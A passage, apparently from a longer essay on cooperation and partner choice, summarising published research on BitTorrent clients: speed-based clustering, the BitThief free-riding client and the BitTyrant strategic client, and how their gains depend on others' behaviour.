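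BitTorrent programs, which were free to choose their partners, formed clusters even though they had no fixed neighbourhoods. In *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems*, Legout, Liogkas and colleagues (2007) set the upload speeds of the programs in their test groups and recorded which ones traded with each other. Programs mostly exchanged data with others of similar speed, since fast ones dropped slow ones. This pattern appeared only when the original source of the file was fast enough to give the programs enough new pieces to trade.

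The programs didn't need ratings or permanent identities, because each one could measure a partner's speed within seconds and check every piece against a known digital fingerprint. The translation buyer has no comparable way to check a partner's work.

Programmers still found ways to exploit the rule. Locher, Moor and colleagues (2006), in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, built a program called BitThief that could download whole files without uploading anything. Like a defector in the theory of leaving, it moved among many partners and collected the free uploads that each one offered to strangers. It also took data from users who had finished downloading and were giving pieces away.

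BitTyrant, a modified BitTorrent program introduced in *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007), uploaded to each partner only as much as it took to keep that partner uploading in return. It used the saved capacity to attract more partners. On real download groups, it improved download performance for a user with a fairly fast connection by a median of 70 per cent over the ordinary program. The researchers changed only the program, so they could attribute the gain to its behaviour.

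But if everyone used such a program, the average user could end up with slower downloads than before. Fast users of the ordinary program had been uploading more than they needed to, and slower users had benefited from the surplus.
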